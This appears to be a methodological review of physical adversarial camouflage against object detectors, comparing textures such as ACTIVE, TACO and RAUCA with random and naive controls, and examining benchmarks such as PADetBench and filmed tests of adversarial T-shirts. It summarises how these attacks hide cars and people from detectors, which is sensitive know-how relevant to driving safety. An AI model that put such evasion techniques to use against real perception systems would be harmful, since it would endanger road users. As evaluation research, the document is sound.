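*ACTIVE* tested a random texture and a naive camouflage pattern on ten combinations of detector and test set. The table shows six of them. The first four detectors were tested on an Audi that was also used for optimisation, and the last two were tested on five other cars.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random | Naive camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
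| YOLOv3 | 90.67% | 70.01% | 60.26% | 19.52% |
| SSD | 92.20% | 79.01% | 59.48% | 33.56% |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.84% | 74.41% | 58.71% | 41.70% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.30% | 69.09% | 67.21% | 45.08% |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54% | 85.65% | 69.62% | 41.55% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.83% | 47.77% | 49.91% | 14.69% |

The ACTIVE texture lowered AP clearly more than both controls on every detector. Naive camouflage lowered AP more than the random texture in every test except the one on Deformable DETR. On Faster R-CNN, naive camouflage lowered AP by 29 points, most of the 46 points that the ACTIVE texture removed. The pattern-specific drop on that detector is therefore 17 points when measured against naive camouflage and 33 points when measured against the random texture.

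*ACTIVE* included two older attacks, Wu and colleagues' search and CAMOU, a 2019 attack that trains a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together. On SSD and Faster R-CNN, both were weaker than the naive camouflage. If they had been compared only with ordinary paint, both would have looked successful, with drops of between 20 and 25 points.

The DAS texture was weaker than the random one on all four detectors tested on the Audi, and Zhou and colleagues found the same on all six detectors in their own test. These results do not prove that optimising the DAS texture had no effect, because the random texture covers the whole body, whereas DAS leaves part of the car in its normal paint. A fair control would put random colours only on the parts that DAS paints.

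The random texture also changes how to interpret a result in new weather. Zhou and colleagues tested their texture in the 16 kinds of weather used for optimisation and in 16 new ones, including rain at night and a dust storm. YOLOv3 detected cars more easily in the new weather with either texture. AP rose from 30.4% to 36.9% with the optimised texture and from 62.3% to 75.2% with the random one. The pattern-specific drop therefore grew from 32 to 38 points, although the AP with the optimised texture alone would suggest that the attack had weakened.

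### Random and naive textures on a truck

*TACO* used a military truck, the M923, and tested it in locations not used in the optimisation. It painted only the body and tarpaulin, about 80% of the visible surface, and left the wheels and bumper unchanged. A box counted as a detection if the detector labelled the vehicle either a car or a truck. Each cell of the table gives AP, then the share of images in which the detector found the truck, both in percent.

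| Texture | YOLOv8 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (one colour) | 73.0 / 74.5 | 72.2 / 72.6 | 61.3 / 62.0 | 83.8 / 86.9 | 63.6 / 74.8 | 64.4 / 66.8 |
| Naive camouflage | 80.6 / 82.4 | 73.1 / 73.8 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 77.7 / 82.3 | 63.2 / 77.2 | 66.2 / 70.5 |
| Random pixels | 67.1 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 73.1 | 55.4 / 56.1 | 82.0 / 84.4 | 59.5 / 69.6 | 64.7 / 65.9 |
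| DTA, re-optimised | 28.7 / 29.1 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 45.3 / 45.6 | 36.3 / 38.5 | 41.2 / 41.3 |
| TACO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 4.5 | 13.8 / 13.5 | 31.6 / 35.6 | 24.1 / 55.1 | 26.0 / 32.5 |

On YOLOv8, the detector the attack targeted, the random texture lowered AP by 6 points and the TACO texture lowered it by 72, so the pattern-specific drop is 66 points. It is at least 35 points on each of the other detectors. This is strong evidence that random colouring does not explain the attack, unless the random pixels were so fine that they blurred into grey. Random blocks like those of Wu and colleagues would have been a harder test.

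In *TACO*, naive camouflage raised YOLOv8's AP on the truck by almost 8 points, whereas a similar control in *ACTIVE* lowered YOLOv3's AP on a car by 30 points. The kind of vehicle is a likely reason for the difference. Photographs of army trucks often show camouflage, so a detector may have learned to associate the two, while camouflaged cars like the Audi in *ACTIVE* are unusual. The scoring may also contribute. *ACTIVE* reports AP for the car class alone, so a camouflaged car detected as a truck would count as a miss, whereas *TACO* accepted either label.

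On FCOS, a one-stage detector, the two scores rank the attacks in opposite orders. The TACO texture is stronger than DTA by AP (24.1% against 36.3%) but much weaker by detection rate, since FCOS still found the truck in 55.1% of images, compared with 38.5% for DTA. False boxes are a plausible cause. *TACO* shows YOLOv8 detecting nonexistent objects around the painted truck, and if FCOS also draws such boxes and labels them as cars or trucks, they would lower AP without hiding the truck. The detection rate is therefore the better measure of whether the truck disappears, and it gives a pattern-specific drop of 14 points on FCOS, compared with 35 points by AP.

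### Circles, cartoons and borrowed patches

*Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) optimised the layout of a texture but not its contents. It placed between 5 and 15 circles on a vehicle's UV map. A random search varied their number, size and position and kept the layout that hid the vehicle in the most views. The circles held plain colours, pictures of animals, cartoons or adversarial patches from earlier attacks ("AdvPatch"). Two further versions used plain-coloured squares and black or white patches.

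None of these versions is a random control, because every layout came from the search. Measuring what the search added would require a version with circles in random places. Comparing the existing versions can show how much the contents of the circles matter when each kind of content has had its own search.

Wang and colleagues first rendered 176 views of the vehicle in Open3D, a simple renderer, and measured the share in which the detector found the vehicle. They then filmed the vehicle in Unreal Engine and repeated the measurement on 300 video frames.

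| Contents | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle, Open3D | 87.50% | 99.43% | 100% | 92.05% |
| Plain circles, Open3D | 26.70% | 57.95% | 88.64% | 42.05% |
| AdvPatch, Open3D | 2.84% | 34.09% | 40.91% | 5.68% |
| Ordinary vehicle, Unreal Engine | 76.33% | 97.00% | 100% | 87.33% |
| Plain circles, Unreal Engine | 29.00% | 75.67% | 83.67% | 63.33% |
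| AdvPatch, Unreal Engine | 34.67% | 74.00% | 81.00% | 47.67% |

In Open3D, the average detection rate was 33 percentage points lower with the borrowed patches than with the plain circles. In Unreal Engine, the gap was less than 4 points, and the plain circles lowered detection more on YOLOv5. The realistic renderer may have lost fine detail in the patches that the simple one kept, but the views also changed, which could have affected the results. Cartoons also did well on YOLOv5 in Open3D, with a detection rate of 5.11%, but in Unreal Engine the rate was 34.67%, the same as for AdvPatch.

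The same experiment compared these layouts with published textures, but part of that comparison is unusable. In the Open3D results, the scores for DAS and DTA are identical to two decimal places on all four detectors. Two different textures would almost never match so closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

### Vehicles seen from above

In aerial images, each vehicle covers so few pixels that even a coarse pattern is hard to resolve. For *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues used images in which one pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground. They wanted patterns that people could apply without a special printer, so some of their textures consist of blocks about 15 cm wide in a few colours. They used four random textures as controls.

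Their score, the effective attack success rate (EASR), gives the texture no credit for vehicles that the detector missed anyway:

$$\text{EASR} = \frac{\text{vehicles newly missed} - \text{vehicles newly found}}{\text{vehicles detected with the original paint}}.$$

If a detector finds 100 vehicles in their original paint, and a texture hides 20 of them but reveals 5 others, the EASR is 15%.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues optimised the textures in PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, and also tested them in Blender, which simulates light more realistically. They averaged the results over three detectors that they had trained on synthetic images.

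| Texture | EASR in PyTorch3D | EASR in Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no restrictions | 95.77% | 70.02% |
| Optimised, blocks, any colours | 94.75% | 63.83% |
| Optimised, blocks, five fixed colours, windows left clear | 12.70% | 44.64% |
| Random, blocks, fixed colours | 3.16% | 20.24% |

This random control is one of the better matched in the simulator experiments, because it has the same block size and kind of palette as the most practical optimised texture. It also covers the windows, which gives it a small advantage. The optimised blocks still did better, by about 10 points in PyTorch3D and 24 in Blender.

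When the renderer changed from PyTorch3D to Blender, the unrestricted attack texture lost 26 points and the random control texture gained 17, so the gap between them shrank from 93 points to 50. A researcher who had tested the random texture only in PyTorch3D and the unrestricted one only in Blender would have reported a gap of 67 points, which is wrong for both renderers. The random blocks are barely larger than an image pixel, so their effect probably depends heavily on how each program smooths fine detail.

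### Copying a rival's texture or optimising it again

A new attack usually has to beat both random paint and older attacks, and researchers disagree about how to compare it fairly with the older ones. They can apply the published texture to their own car, or rerun the older method for the new car, scene and detector.

Copying a texture has two practical advantages over re-implementing the method. The method's inventors have usually tuned their texture carefully, and a rival has little reason to do the same. Re-implementing can also fail, and a reader who saw only the failed version in a results table would think the method itself was weak. Wu and colleagues tried to rebuild CAMOU without public code, could not make it work and left it out of their comparison. *ACTIVE* later rebuilt both CAMOU and Wu and colleagues' search, and the two were about equally strong on YOLOv3.

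A texture made for one car, detector and kind of weather may do badly elsewhere even if the method behind it is good. Copying the texture into a new setting shows how dangerous it is there. Comparing the methods that produce textures requires re-optimising with each method for the same car, detector and weather.

*ACTIVE* re-optimised its rivals where it could. It reran CAMOU, Wu and colleagues' search and DTA on the Audi with YOLOv3 as the target, and used its own improved renderer for DTA. It copied the DAS and FCA textures, which their inventors had already made for the same Audi and simulated town. This is good evidence that the ACTIVE method beats DTA, and somewhat weaker evidence that it beats DAS and FCA. On the five other cars, the ACTIVE texture had the further advantage of having been optimised on several car models, while the rival textures had been optimised only on the Audi.

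*TACO* re-optimised DTA for its truck and scenes and reported DTA results only for that version. All six detectors had a lower AP with the TACO texture than with the DTA texture, which is fair evidence that TACO beats DTA on this truck. But DTA dates from 2022, and the paper did not re-optimise the stronger ACTIVE or RAUCA methods.

Zhou and colleagues copied every rival texture without re-optimising it. They argue that this is fair because DAS and FCA came from a similar set-up and DTA and ACTIVE were intended for general use. Their own results cast some doubt on this. The RAUCA texture lowered YOLOv3's AP to 30.4%, compared with 43.9% for ACTIVE, but they had trained RAUCA in the same 16 kinds of weather used in the test. When they trained it in a single kind of weather, AP was 42%. Most of RAUCA's 13.5-point lead may therefore come from the training weather, which they could also have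 used for ACTIVE if they had re-optimised it.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, tried to remove differences in mapping. They converted five published textures and their own to one UV map, with one mask marking the paintable parts of the car. They filmed the car from eight heights in steps of 2 degrees, for a total of 1,440 viewing directions. The shared mask makes the painted areas equal, but they did not re-optimise the five published textures. A DTA or ACTIVE pattern, designed for world-aligned mapping, may lie differently on the car after the conversion.

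The AP of the same attacks on YOLOv3 varies widely between the three tests.

| Texture | Test in *ACTIVE* | Test by Zhou and colleagues | Test by Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 90.7% | 70.0% | 90.2% |
| Random | 70.0% | 62.3% | not tested |
| DAS | 88.5% | 63.8% | 86.8% |
| FCA | 76.9% | 55.5% | 52.6% |
| DTA | 33.3% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| ACTIVE | 19.5% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
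| RAUCA | – | 30.4% | 13.2% |
| Gradient calibration | – | – | 2.2% |

DTA is 44 points ahead of FCA in the test that re-optimised it, 5 points ahead in the test that copied it and 2 points behind in the test that converted it. The tests also differ in weather, views and the copy of YOLOv3 they use, so re-optimisation is only one possible reason the gap varies. Shared benchmarks such as PADetBench remove some of these differences by testing every attack in the same simulator.

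Every paper in the table ranks its own texture first. The gradient-calibration texture leads RAUCA by 11 points, but the best evidence for its method comes from a test in which Liang and colleagues switched off their two changes to the optimisation and kept the car, map, mask and views the same. AP rose from 2.16% to 11.75% on YOLOv3 and from 14.57% to 40.95% on Faster R-CNN, so the changes make the attack much stronger. However, the simplified version was level with the converted RAUCA texture on YOLOv3, so the lead over RAUCA may partly reflect optimisation for this particular set-up.

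The table that breaks down scores by camera height may also mix two kinds of score. All 40 figures for the rival textures are whole multiples of 1/181, as they would be if each were the share of 181 images in which the detector found the car. (A full circle in steps of 2 degrees takes 181 images if the last repeats the first.) Most of the figures for ordinary paint, and all the figures above zero for the new texture, are not multiples of 1/181. False boxes could produce such values in a real AP, but it would be strange for them to affect only these two rows. The FCOS results in *TACO* show how much the two kinds of score can differ.

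In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues tested attacks on a different kind of model, which combines images from six cameras on a car into an overhead map of the surroundings and then places 3D boxes on it. Their new attack, BEVCA, weakens the target vehicle's traces in that map. They compared it with six published patterns, which they used without adapting them. Five of these were made to fool ordinary detectors that process one image at a time.

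On the main target model, BEVFormer-base, AP was 61.8% with ordinary paint, between 55.9% and 60.1% with the copied patterns, and 19.1% with BEVCA. AP here is based on the ground distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, so it is not comparable with the other figures in this section. The results support the conclusion that the old textures do little harm to the new kind of model, but they do not show that the old methods would fail if someone used them to target that kind of model.

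A further experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. They used the same car and renderer to optimise a texture for BEVFormer-base, but with the objective of lowering the model's detection scores, as most older methods do. The resulting AP was 56.4%, barely lower than with the copied textures. Re-optimising a rival method might therefore have changed little, though the evidence is limited because Lyu and colleagues tested only one such texture and built it themselves, while proposing a competing method.

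### Recent comparisons without a random texture

*TACO* includes a random texture, but neither Liang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues do. This omission matters little for the largest effects. If random paint lowered YOLOv3's score by about 21 points, as it did in *ACTIVE*, the gradient-calibration texture would still cause a pattern-specific drop of more than 65 points.

A random-texture control matters more for the weaker textures and for certain detectors. Random paint removed 36 points of AP from Deformable DETR in *ACTIVE*, so a large total drop on a related model could include a large effect that random paint would also have. The control also matters more at some camera heights. In the test by Liang and colleagues, YOLOv3 had an AP of only 45.3% on the ordinary car from 60 degrees above the horizontal, and four of the six textures brought it below 1%. A random texture might have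 come close to that.

The lack of a random-texture control is most serious for the copied textures in the test by Lyu and colleagues. Those textures lowered AP on BEVFormer-base by 2 to 6 points, which any unusual paint might do, so the test can't show whether attacks on ordinary detectors transfer to these models at all. On the smallest model, BEVFormer-tiny, even BEVCA lowered AP by only 13 points, from 51.4% to 38.1%. Random paint caused a larger drop for most of the detectors in *ACTIVE*, and without a random texture on the same car, it is impossible to tell how much of BEVCA's effect comes from the optimisation.

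## Benchmarks that put many attacks through one simulator

In three tests on YOLOv3, the AP of a car with DTA's texture ranged from 33% to 55%, partly because each team chose its own scenes, cars and camera positions. A shared benchmark removes those differences by rendering every pattern from the same views. PADetBench, whose journal version Lian and colleagues published in November 2025, does this in CARLA for 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Eight of the attacks target vehicles, 12 target people and three target traffic signs.

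### 7,200 matched images per attack

Lian and colleagues placed each object in every combination of weather, location and camera position. Camera position includes the altitude angle, which is the camera's angle above the horizontal as seen from the object, and the azimuth, which is its direction around the object.

$$3 \text{ objects} \times 10 \text{ weathers} \times 2 \text{ altitude angles} \times 8 \text{ azimuths} \times 5 \text{ distances} \times 3 \text{ locations} = 7{,}200$$

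They rendered one such set for each of the 20 attacks on vehicles and people. Vehicles and people also each have a clean set and a set with random noise on the objects, for a total of 24 sets and 172,800 images. Every image of a car with adversarial paint therefore has two counterparts with the same car, sun and camera, one with ordinary paint and one with random noise.

The matching is excellent, but the 7,200 images show only three cars in three places. If a texture happens to work badly on one car, that affects a third of the images, and adding weather conditions or angles would not correct it. The matched images would also allow the McNemar test and the conditional ASR, but the benchmark's tables give only averages.

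The traffic-sign test is smaller and has no noise set. One attack, RP2, lowered YOLOv8's recall on signs from 94.2% to 86.8%, but it is unclear whether any other pattern would have done the same.

### Results against clean images

Lian and colleagues report that some vehicle attacks, such as ACTIVE, exceed an ASR of 70%, while others stay below 20%. Most attacks on people also stay below 20%. The strongest of those, the repeating cloth pattern AdvTexture, had a median ASR of 7% over the 48 detectors.

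They suggest that the best vehicle attacks take the object's three-dimensional shape into account, while most attacks on people are flat patches that work from a few directions. To make the patches more effective, they covered the person's whole surface with them. Patches on the front alone worked no better than noise against VarifocalNet, a one-stage detector, which still detected 77% to 79% of people with the patches and 77% with noise. Covering the whole surface lowered detection to between 73% and 75%.

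The headline figures depend on whether ASR is measured by recall or AP. By recall, which Lian and colleagues prefer, ACTIVE's highest ASR is 69%, on DETR. It passes 70% only by AP, which gives 92% on DETR and 82% on Faster R-CNN. AdvTexture's ASR on Faster R-CNN is 11% by recall and 37% by AP, so the 20% ceiling for attacks on people does not hold under AP.

### Recomputing the results against noise

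The benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) is the relative fall from the clean score, so it includes any fall that noise alone would have caused. Replacing the clean score with the noise score in the same formula gives the relative fall from the noise score. The table shows this fall for recall on Faster R-CNN, which detected 84.6% of the ordinary vehicles.

| Pattern | Recall | ASR against clean | ASR against noise |
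|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 47.9% | 43% | – |
| ACTIVE | 26.8% | 68% | 44% |
| CAMOU | 33.7% | 60% | 30% |
| POOPatch | 41.7% | 51% | 13% |
| RPAU | 53.2% | 37% | −11% |
| 3D²Fool | 75.2% | 11% | −57% |

Noise alone has an ASR of 43%, higher than two of the five attacks. Faster R-CNN found more vehicles with RPAU on them than with noise, although RPAU's ASR of 37% looks moderately successful on its own. ACTIVE and CAMOU are clearly stronger than noise.

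Random noise is even more disruptive on DETR, where its ASR is 56% by recall and 82% by AP. The AP figure is above the 70% mark that Lian and colleagues use to describe the strongest attacks.

Averaging the recall scores over groups of detectors shows where the optimised patterns have an advantage.

| Pattern | 15 two-stage detectors | 8 transformer-based detectors | 5 YOLO detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
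| Ordinary paint | 90.5% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Random noise | 70.4% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| ACTIVE | 50.9% | 77.0% | 92.4% |
| CAMOU | 57.9% | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| POOPatch | 60.6% | 83.6% | 94.4% |
| RPAU | 71.6% | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| 3D²Fool | 85.8% | 87.7% | 96.0% |

On the two-stage detectors, ACTIVE's total drop is 40 points, and noise accounts for about half of it. On the YOLO detectors, the total drop is less than 5 points, and the pattern-specific drop is about 1 point.

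The noise also affects what we can conclude from the benchmark's smaller tests, in which Lian and colleagues varied one condition at a time over about 100 images. The table gives recall on Faster R-CNN.

| Condition that varies | Ordinary paint | Noise | ACTIVE | Total drop (points) | Pattern-specific drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 98.8% | 85.0% | 56.2% | 42.6 | 28.8 |
| Location | 99.0% | 86.5% | 74.0% | 25.0 | 12.5 |
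| Azimuth | 100% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 23.0 | 9.0 |
| Altitude angle | 85.0% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 39.0 | 3.0 |

ACTIVE's total drop is almost as large when the altitude angle varies as when the weather varies. But a noise texture alone causes nearly all of the drop in the altitude test, and the remaining 3 points, about three images, could be chance. Almost any change to the paint seems to make a car hard to detect from unusual heights, so a researcher who compared only the clean and attacked images would wrongly conclude that ACTIVE's texture works well there.

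The noise made much less difference for people. Faster R-CNN's recall was 69.0% on people in ordinary clothes, 68.2% with noise and 61.5% with AdvTexture, so nearly all of the small drop with AdvTexture is specific to its pattern.

An earlier and smaller benchmark shows why a noise score is useful when attacks are weak. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2023) used CARLA to build the DCI dataset, which covers eight scenes, more than 40 angles and 20 distances, and tested three attacks on three detectors. The strongest attack, ASA, lowered AP by 14.51% on average, and the most resistant detector, YOLOv6, lost only 6.59% on average. In PADetBench, noise lowered YOLOv6's AP by 8 points. The scenes differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but unoptimised paint can cause a drop of about 6.59%.

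Later results, at least for older detectors, do not support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that attacks may be approaching a limit. In the test of gradient calibration, the new texture cut YOLOv3's AP from 90% to 2%.

### Is the noise a matched control?

Lian and colleagues describe the noise as random changes within an ℓ∞ bound, which means no colour value can change by more than a fixed amount. If the limit were 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a grey door at 0.5 would stay between 0.4 and 0.6. An optimised texture could make the same door black, white and yellow. The noise therefore keeps much of the car's original appearance, while many of the attacks replace it. If the noise also varies independently from pixel to pixel, much of it will blur away at a distance.

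This makes the mild noise a poor match for a repainted car, although it still lowered recall on the two-stage detectors by 20 points. If RPAU cannot beat this noise on Faster R-CNN, there is no sign that its optimisation helps against that detector. The mismatch matters more for ACTIVE, which does beat the noise, because part of its lead may come from stronger colours or larger shapes that a random pattern could also have.

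Two of the vehicle patterns, POOPatch and 3D²Fool, can serve as bolder controls. They were optimised to fool models that estimate distance from a single image, and Lian and colleagues included them to see whether they would also fool object detectors. On the two-stage detectors, POOPatch lowered recall by 30 points and 3D²Fool by 5. ACTIVE's pattern-specific drop is about 20 points with noise as the control, 10 with POOPatch and 35 with 3D²Fool. Neither pattern is random, and POOPatch may exploit a weakness that distance and detection models share. Still, the 10-point figure is a more cautious estimate than the 20-point one of what ACTIVE gains from targeting a detector.

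PADetBench uses one noise set for all eight vehicle attacks. That set cannot match every attack in coarseness, colours and painted area, or show how much random patterns vary in strength. New textures are easy to import into the benchmark's software, so adding several random ones would mainly take computing time.

### The case for recall

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to AP because an attack aims to cause errors. They define the error rate as 1 − recall, the share of real objects that the detector misses. Their argument is good when the claim is that an object disappears, because AP can also fall when the detector draws extra boxes elsewhere, as probably happened with the TACO texture on FCOS.

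However, recall does not count false detections. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, published with Armory, a software library for testing attacks and defences, shows how much recall can therefore miss. Its table covers two attacks on 20 street images, without a defence.

| Attack | Real objects found | False detections per image | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 4.10 | 79% |
| Robust DPatch | 65% | 4.80 | 72% |
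| Adversarial Patch | 57% | 42.55 | 38% |

The share of objects found differs by only 8 points between the two attacks, but Adversarial Patch produces about nine times as many false detections. Braking for nonexistent obstacles is also dangerous, so assessing a driving system requires both figures. Armory lists scores for clean and attacked images but not for a random patch, so it is unclear how many of the extra false detections any busy pattern would have caused.

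### What the 0.5 stands for

Lian and colleagues describe their main scores, mAP50 and mAR50 (mean average recall), as using a "confidence threshold of 0.5". In the usual COCO notation, the 50 refers to an IoU threshold of 0.5, and AP has no single confidence threshold.

The results fit the usual meaning better. DAB-DETR, a transformer-based detector, had a recall of 92.8% on cars with the ACTIVE texture but an AP of only 19.4%. If recall counted only boxes with confidence above 0.5, the detector would need a huge number of confident false detections to bring AP so low. More likely, recall also counts low-confidence boxes, which many systems would discard.

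The benchmark's recall can therefore stay high even when an attack has cut a detector's confidence almost to zero. On DAB-DETR, whether attacks appear more harmful than noise depends on which score is used.

| Pattern | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 98.0% | 83.8% |
| Random noise | 90.9% | 39.1% |
| ACTIVE | 92.8% | 19.4% |

By recall, noise is slightly stronger than ACTIVE. By AP, ACTIVE is stronger by 20 points.

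Lian and colleagues recognise that a score at one threshold can miss a fall in confidence, so they add averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If those are IoU thresholds, the averages measure how tightly the boxes fit the objects and do not solve the problem. Recall at a stated confidence threshold, such as 0.5, together with the number of false detections, would show more directly what a working system would miss.

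### Why attacks look weaker than in the original papers

Many attacks did worse in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to using detectors that are newer and more robust than the original targets, and images that cover a wider range of conditions.

To test the effect of the conditions, they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, and tried to reproduce *ACTIVE*'s results for five patterns on three detectors. All 15 scores were within two points of the originals, which is good evidence that they imported the ACTIVE, DTA and CAMOU textures correctly.

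It is weaker evidence that the wider conditions explain the gap. The table compares AP in the reduced test with AP in the full benchmark for the two detectors in both.

| Detector and test | Ordinary paint | Random | ACTIVE | Pattern-specific drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, reduced | 93% | 85% | 41% | 44 |
| YOLOv7, full | 91% | 77% | 76% | 1 |
| PVT, reduced | 89% | 78% | 51% | 27 |
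| PVT, full | 83% | 72% | 36% | 36 |

On YOLOv7, the attack's advantage over a random pattern almost disappeared in the full benchmark. Both tests used YOLOv7, so newer detectors cannot explain the drop. On PVT, a transformer-based detector, the attack became more effective in the full benchmark, both in total and relative to the random pattern, so difficult weather and long distances do not weaken it on every detector. Other differences between the two tests, such as the car models or the exact detector weights, may also have contributed.

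### Borrowed textures and unfamiliar detectors

PADetBench imports finished patterns without re-optimising them for its own cars and detectors. Like any test of copied textures, it therefore evaluates the patterns rather than the methods that produced them.

This affects some patterns more than others. ACTIVE's repeating pattern fits any car, but the shapes in FCA's texture may land in the wrong places on a car it was not made for. APPA was designed for aerial images, and POOPatch and 3D²Fool were not meant for object detectors. A low score for 3D²Fool is therefore little evidence of how well it attacks distance estimation. ACTIVE and CAMOU, the two strongest of the five attacks in the recomputed results, both came from methods that learn from simulator images, which may help them in a benchmark that uses a simulator.

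The same problem affects the ranking of detectors. Most of the vehicle patterns were optimised for other models, so the benchmark is largely a black-box test for the newer YOLO versions. Recall barely fell for the YOLO series, which Lian and colleagues call robust. But when *TACO* optimised a texture for YOLOv8 itself, AP on a truck fell from 73% to 1%. YOLOv8 seems to resist patterns made for other detectors, but this result makes it doubtful that it is robust to attacks in general, even though the vehicle and the score differ from those in PADetBench.

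Testing each detector with one pattern optimised for it, alongside the borrowed ones, would distinguish between those two explanations. Doing this for all 48 detectors would take a lot of computation, but testing a few from each family would be enough to check whether the ranking holds. The newest YOLO version in the benchmark is YOLOv8, from 2023, so the results also don't show how well current models such as YOLO26 resist either kind of pattern.

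## Experiments with printed and displayed patterns

A simulator can show exactly the same view of a car with any number of textures, which is impossible with a real camera. Between two recordings, the sun moves, people shift their weight, cloth folds in new places and the camera adjusts its exposure. Even with the camera on a tripod in a still room, sensor noise makes every frame slightly different, which is enough to change whether the detector reports an object whose confidence score is close to the threshold.

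Researchers deal with this in several ways, none of which removes every difference.

| Method | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing every pattern from a fixed list of positions | Place, distance, height of the pattern | Pose, light, exact aim of the camera |
| Filming people as they turn on the spot | Person, place, range of angles | Pose, folds in the cloth, exact angle of each frame |
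| Averaging over long recordings | Object and place | Light, movement, share of frames from each condition |
| Putting a screen in front of a cardboard figure | Almost everything | The pattern glows, and the "person" is flat |

With any of these methods, recording the control before and after the attack helps reveal a change in the light, which appears as a difference between the two control recordings.

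Controls are more expensive and take more work in physical tests. Adding one to a test that pastes patterns into images takes a few lines of code, but a control garment needs cloth, a printer, a tailor and more filming. This may be why many physical tests have only one control or none.

### Posters, shirts and paper dolls

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one that searched for car textures in CARLA, used a fixed list of positions in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They photographed each of ten posters in 15 places, at two distances and two heights, for 600 images in total, and added another 30 without a poster.

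Seven of the posters were optimised patches and three were controls. One control was plain white. Another was a crop from a painting by Georges Seurat, which resembled the best patch because both seemed to contain people and umbrellas. The third was the best patch, held upside down.

The upside-down patch is an unusually well-matched control because it has the same ink, paper, area, colours and shapes as the attack. It also costs nothing to make. If it had hidden people, the result would have been ambiguous, because an optimised patch might work at any angle. But it performed poorly, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the patch exploits something specific that the detector has learned rather than a general weakness to busy patterns. Turning the patch upside down also inverts any people in it, and upright figures might have been enough to confuse the detector. The Seurat crop tests this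 possibility because it contains upright figures, and it too was weaker than the optimised patches.

FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to the adversarial posters, even though nobody had optimised a patch for it. Control posters covering the same area did not fool it, which suggests that occlusion alone did not cause the failures. Occlusion was a possible cause because FCOS estimates how close each point is to the centre of an object, so covering the middle of a person might disrupt it.

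Wu and colleagues counted an attack as a full success if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if a box covered less than half of the person. Partial boxes can make an attack look strong or weak depending on the overlap threshold, and reporting the two kinds of success separately avoids this problem.

They then printed eight shirts and photographed one wearer in ten places, from the front and back and at two distances, for 320 photographs in all. The only control was another 40 photographs without an adversarial shirt. The best shirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well on other detectors. With 40 photographs per shirt, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if photographs from the same place tend to give the same result.

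The photographs in ordinary clothes show whether people were hard to detect in those views, but not whether any boldly printed shirt would have reduced detection as much. The poster controls cannot show this either, since detectors may react differently to a shirt and a poster. FCOS, for example, was the detector most vulnerable to the posters but was quite robust to the shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the shirts look more like the clothes in its training photographs.

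A third experiment used "paper dolls". Wu and colleagues printed 20 photographs, laid paper patches on the people in them and photographed the result. This keeps the pose and scene almost as fixed as in software, but the image still passes through a real camera. The patches were only slightly more effective on the dolls than on the posters, and both were weaker than in the pasted test. Differences in pose and movement therefore explain little of the loss in effectiveness. Wu and colleagues attribute most of it to the camera's processing, the limited number of pixels and file compression. Printing errors could also contribute, because they affect both the dolls and the posters.

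### Clothes in random colours

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, introduced AdvTexture, the repeating cloth pattern that several later benchmarks include. They also made a T-shirt from cloth printed with repeating random colours, which the shirt experiment had lacked.

Three people wore each garment and turned slowly 2 m from a camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway outdoors. Hu and colleagues took 32 frames from each of the six videos, or 192 per garment, and labeled the people by hand. They counted a person as detected if any box above the confidence threshold had an IoU greater than 0.5, and averaged the attack success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

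| Detector | ASR, random T-shirt | ASR, optimised T-shirt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% | 65.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.0% | 70.1% | 70.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 93.0% | 93.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.0% | 85.5% | 85.5 |

These results are among the clearest from any filmed test. An average of zero means that Faster R-CNN found the person in the random T-shirt in all 192 frames, even at a threshold of 0.9, so difficult views and bright cloth don't explain any of the detector's misses. The camera was also close enough that distance is unlikely to have blurred the random colours into grey.

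The T-shirts made for other detectors provide a second control, with patterns as bold as the attack's. Hu and colleagues found that the T-shirt optimised for YOLOv2 never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. On those two models, an optimised pattern was no more effective than random colours unless it suited the model. On YOLOv2, however, T-shirts made for the other three detectors had ASRs of 52% to 62%, so optimising for YOLOv2 itself added only 13 to 23 points. Most of the effect on YOLOv2 comes from something that the four optimised patterns share and the random one lacks.

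The experiment used only one random pattern, and six videos per garment provide much less evidence than 192 independent frames would. For YOLOv3, Hu and colleagues halved the size of the images because the people in the videos were larger than those the pattern had been optimised to hide. They did this for both T-shirts, so the comparison is fair, but the smaller size suits the attack.

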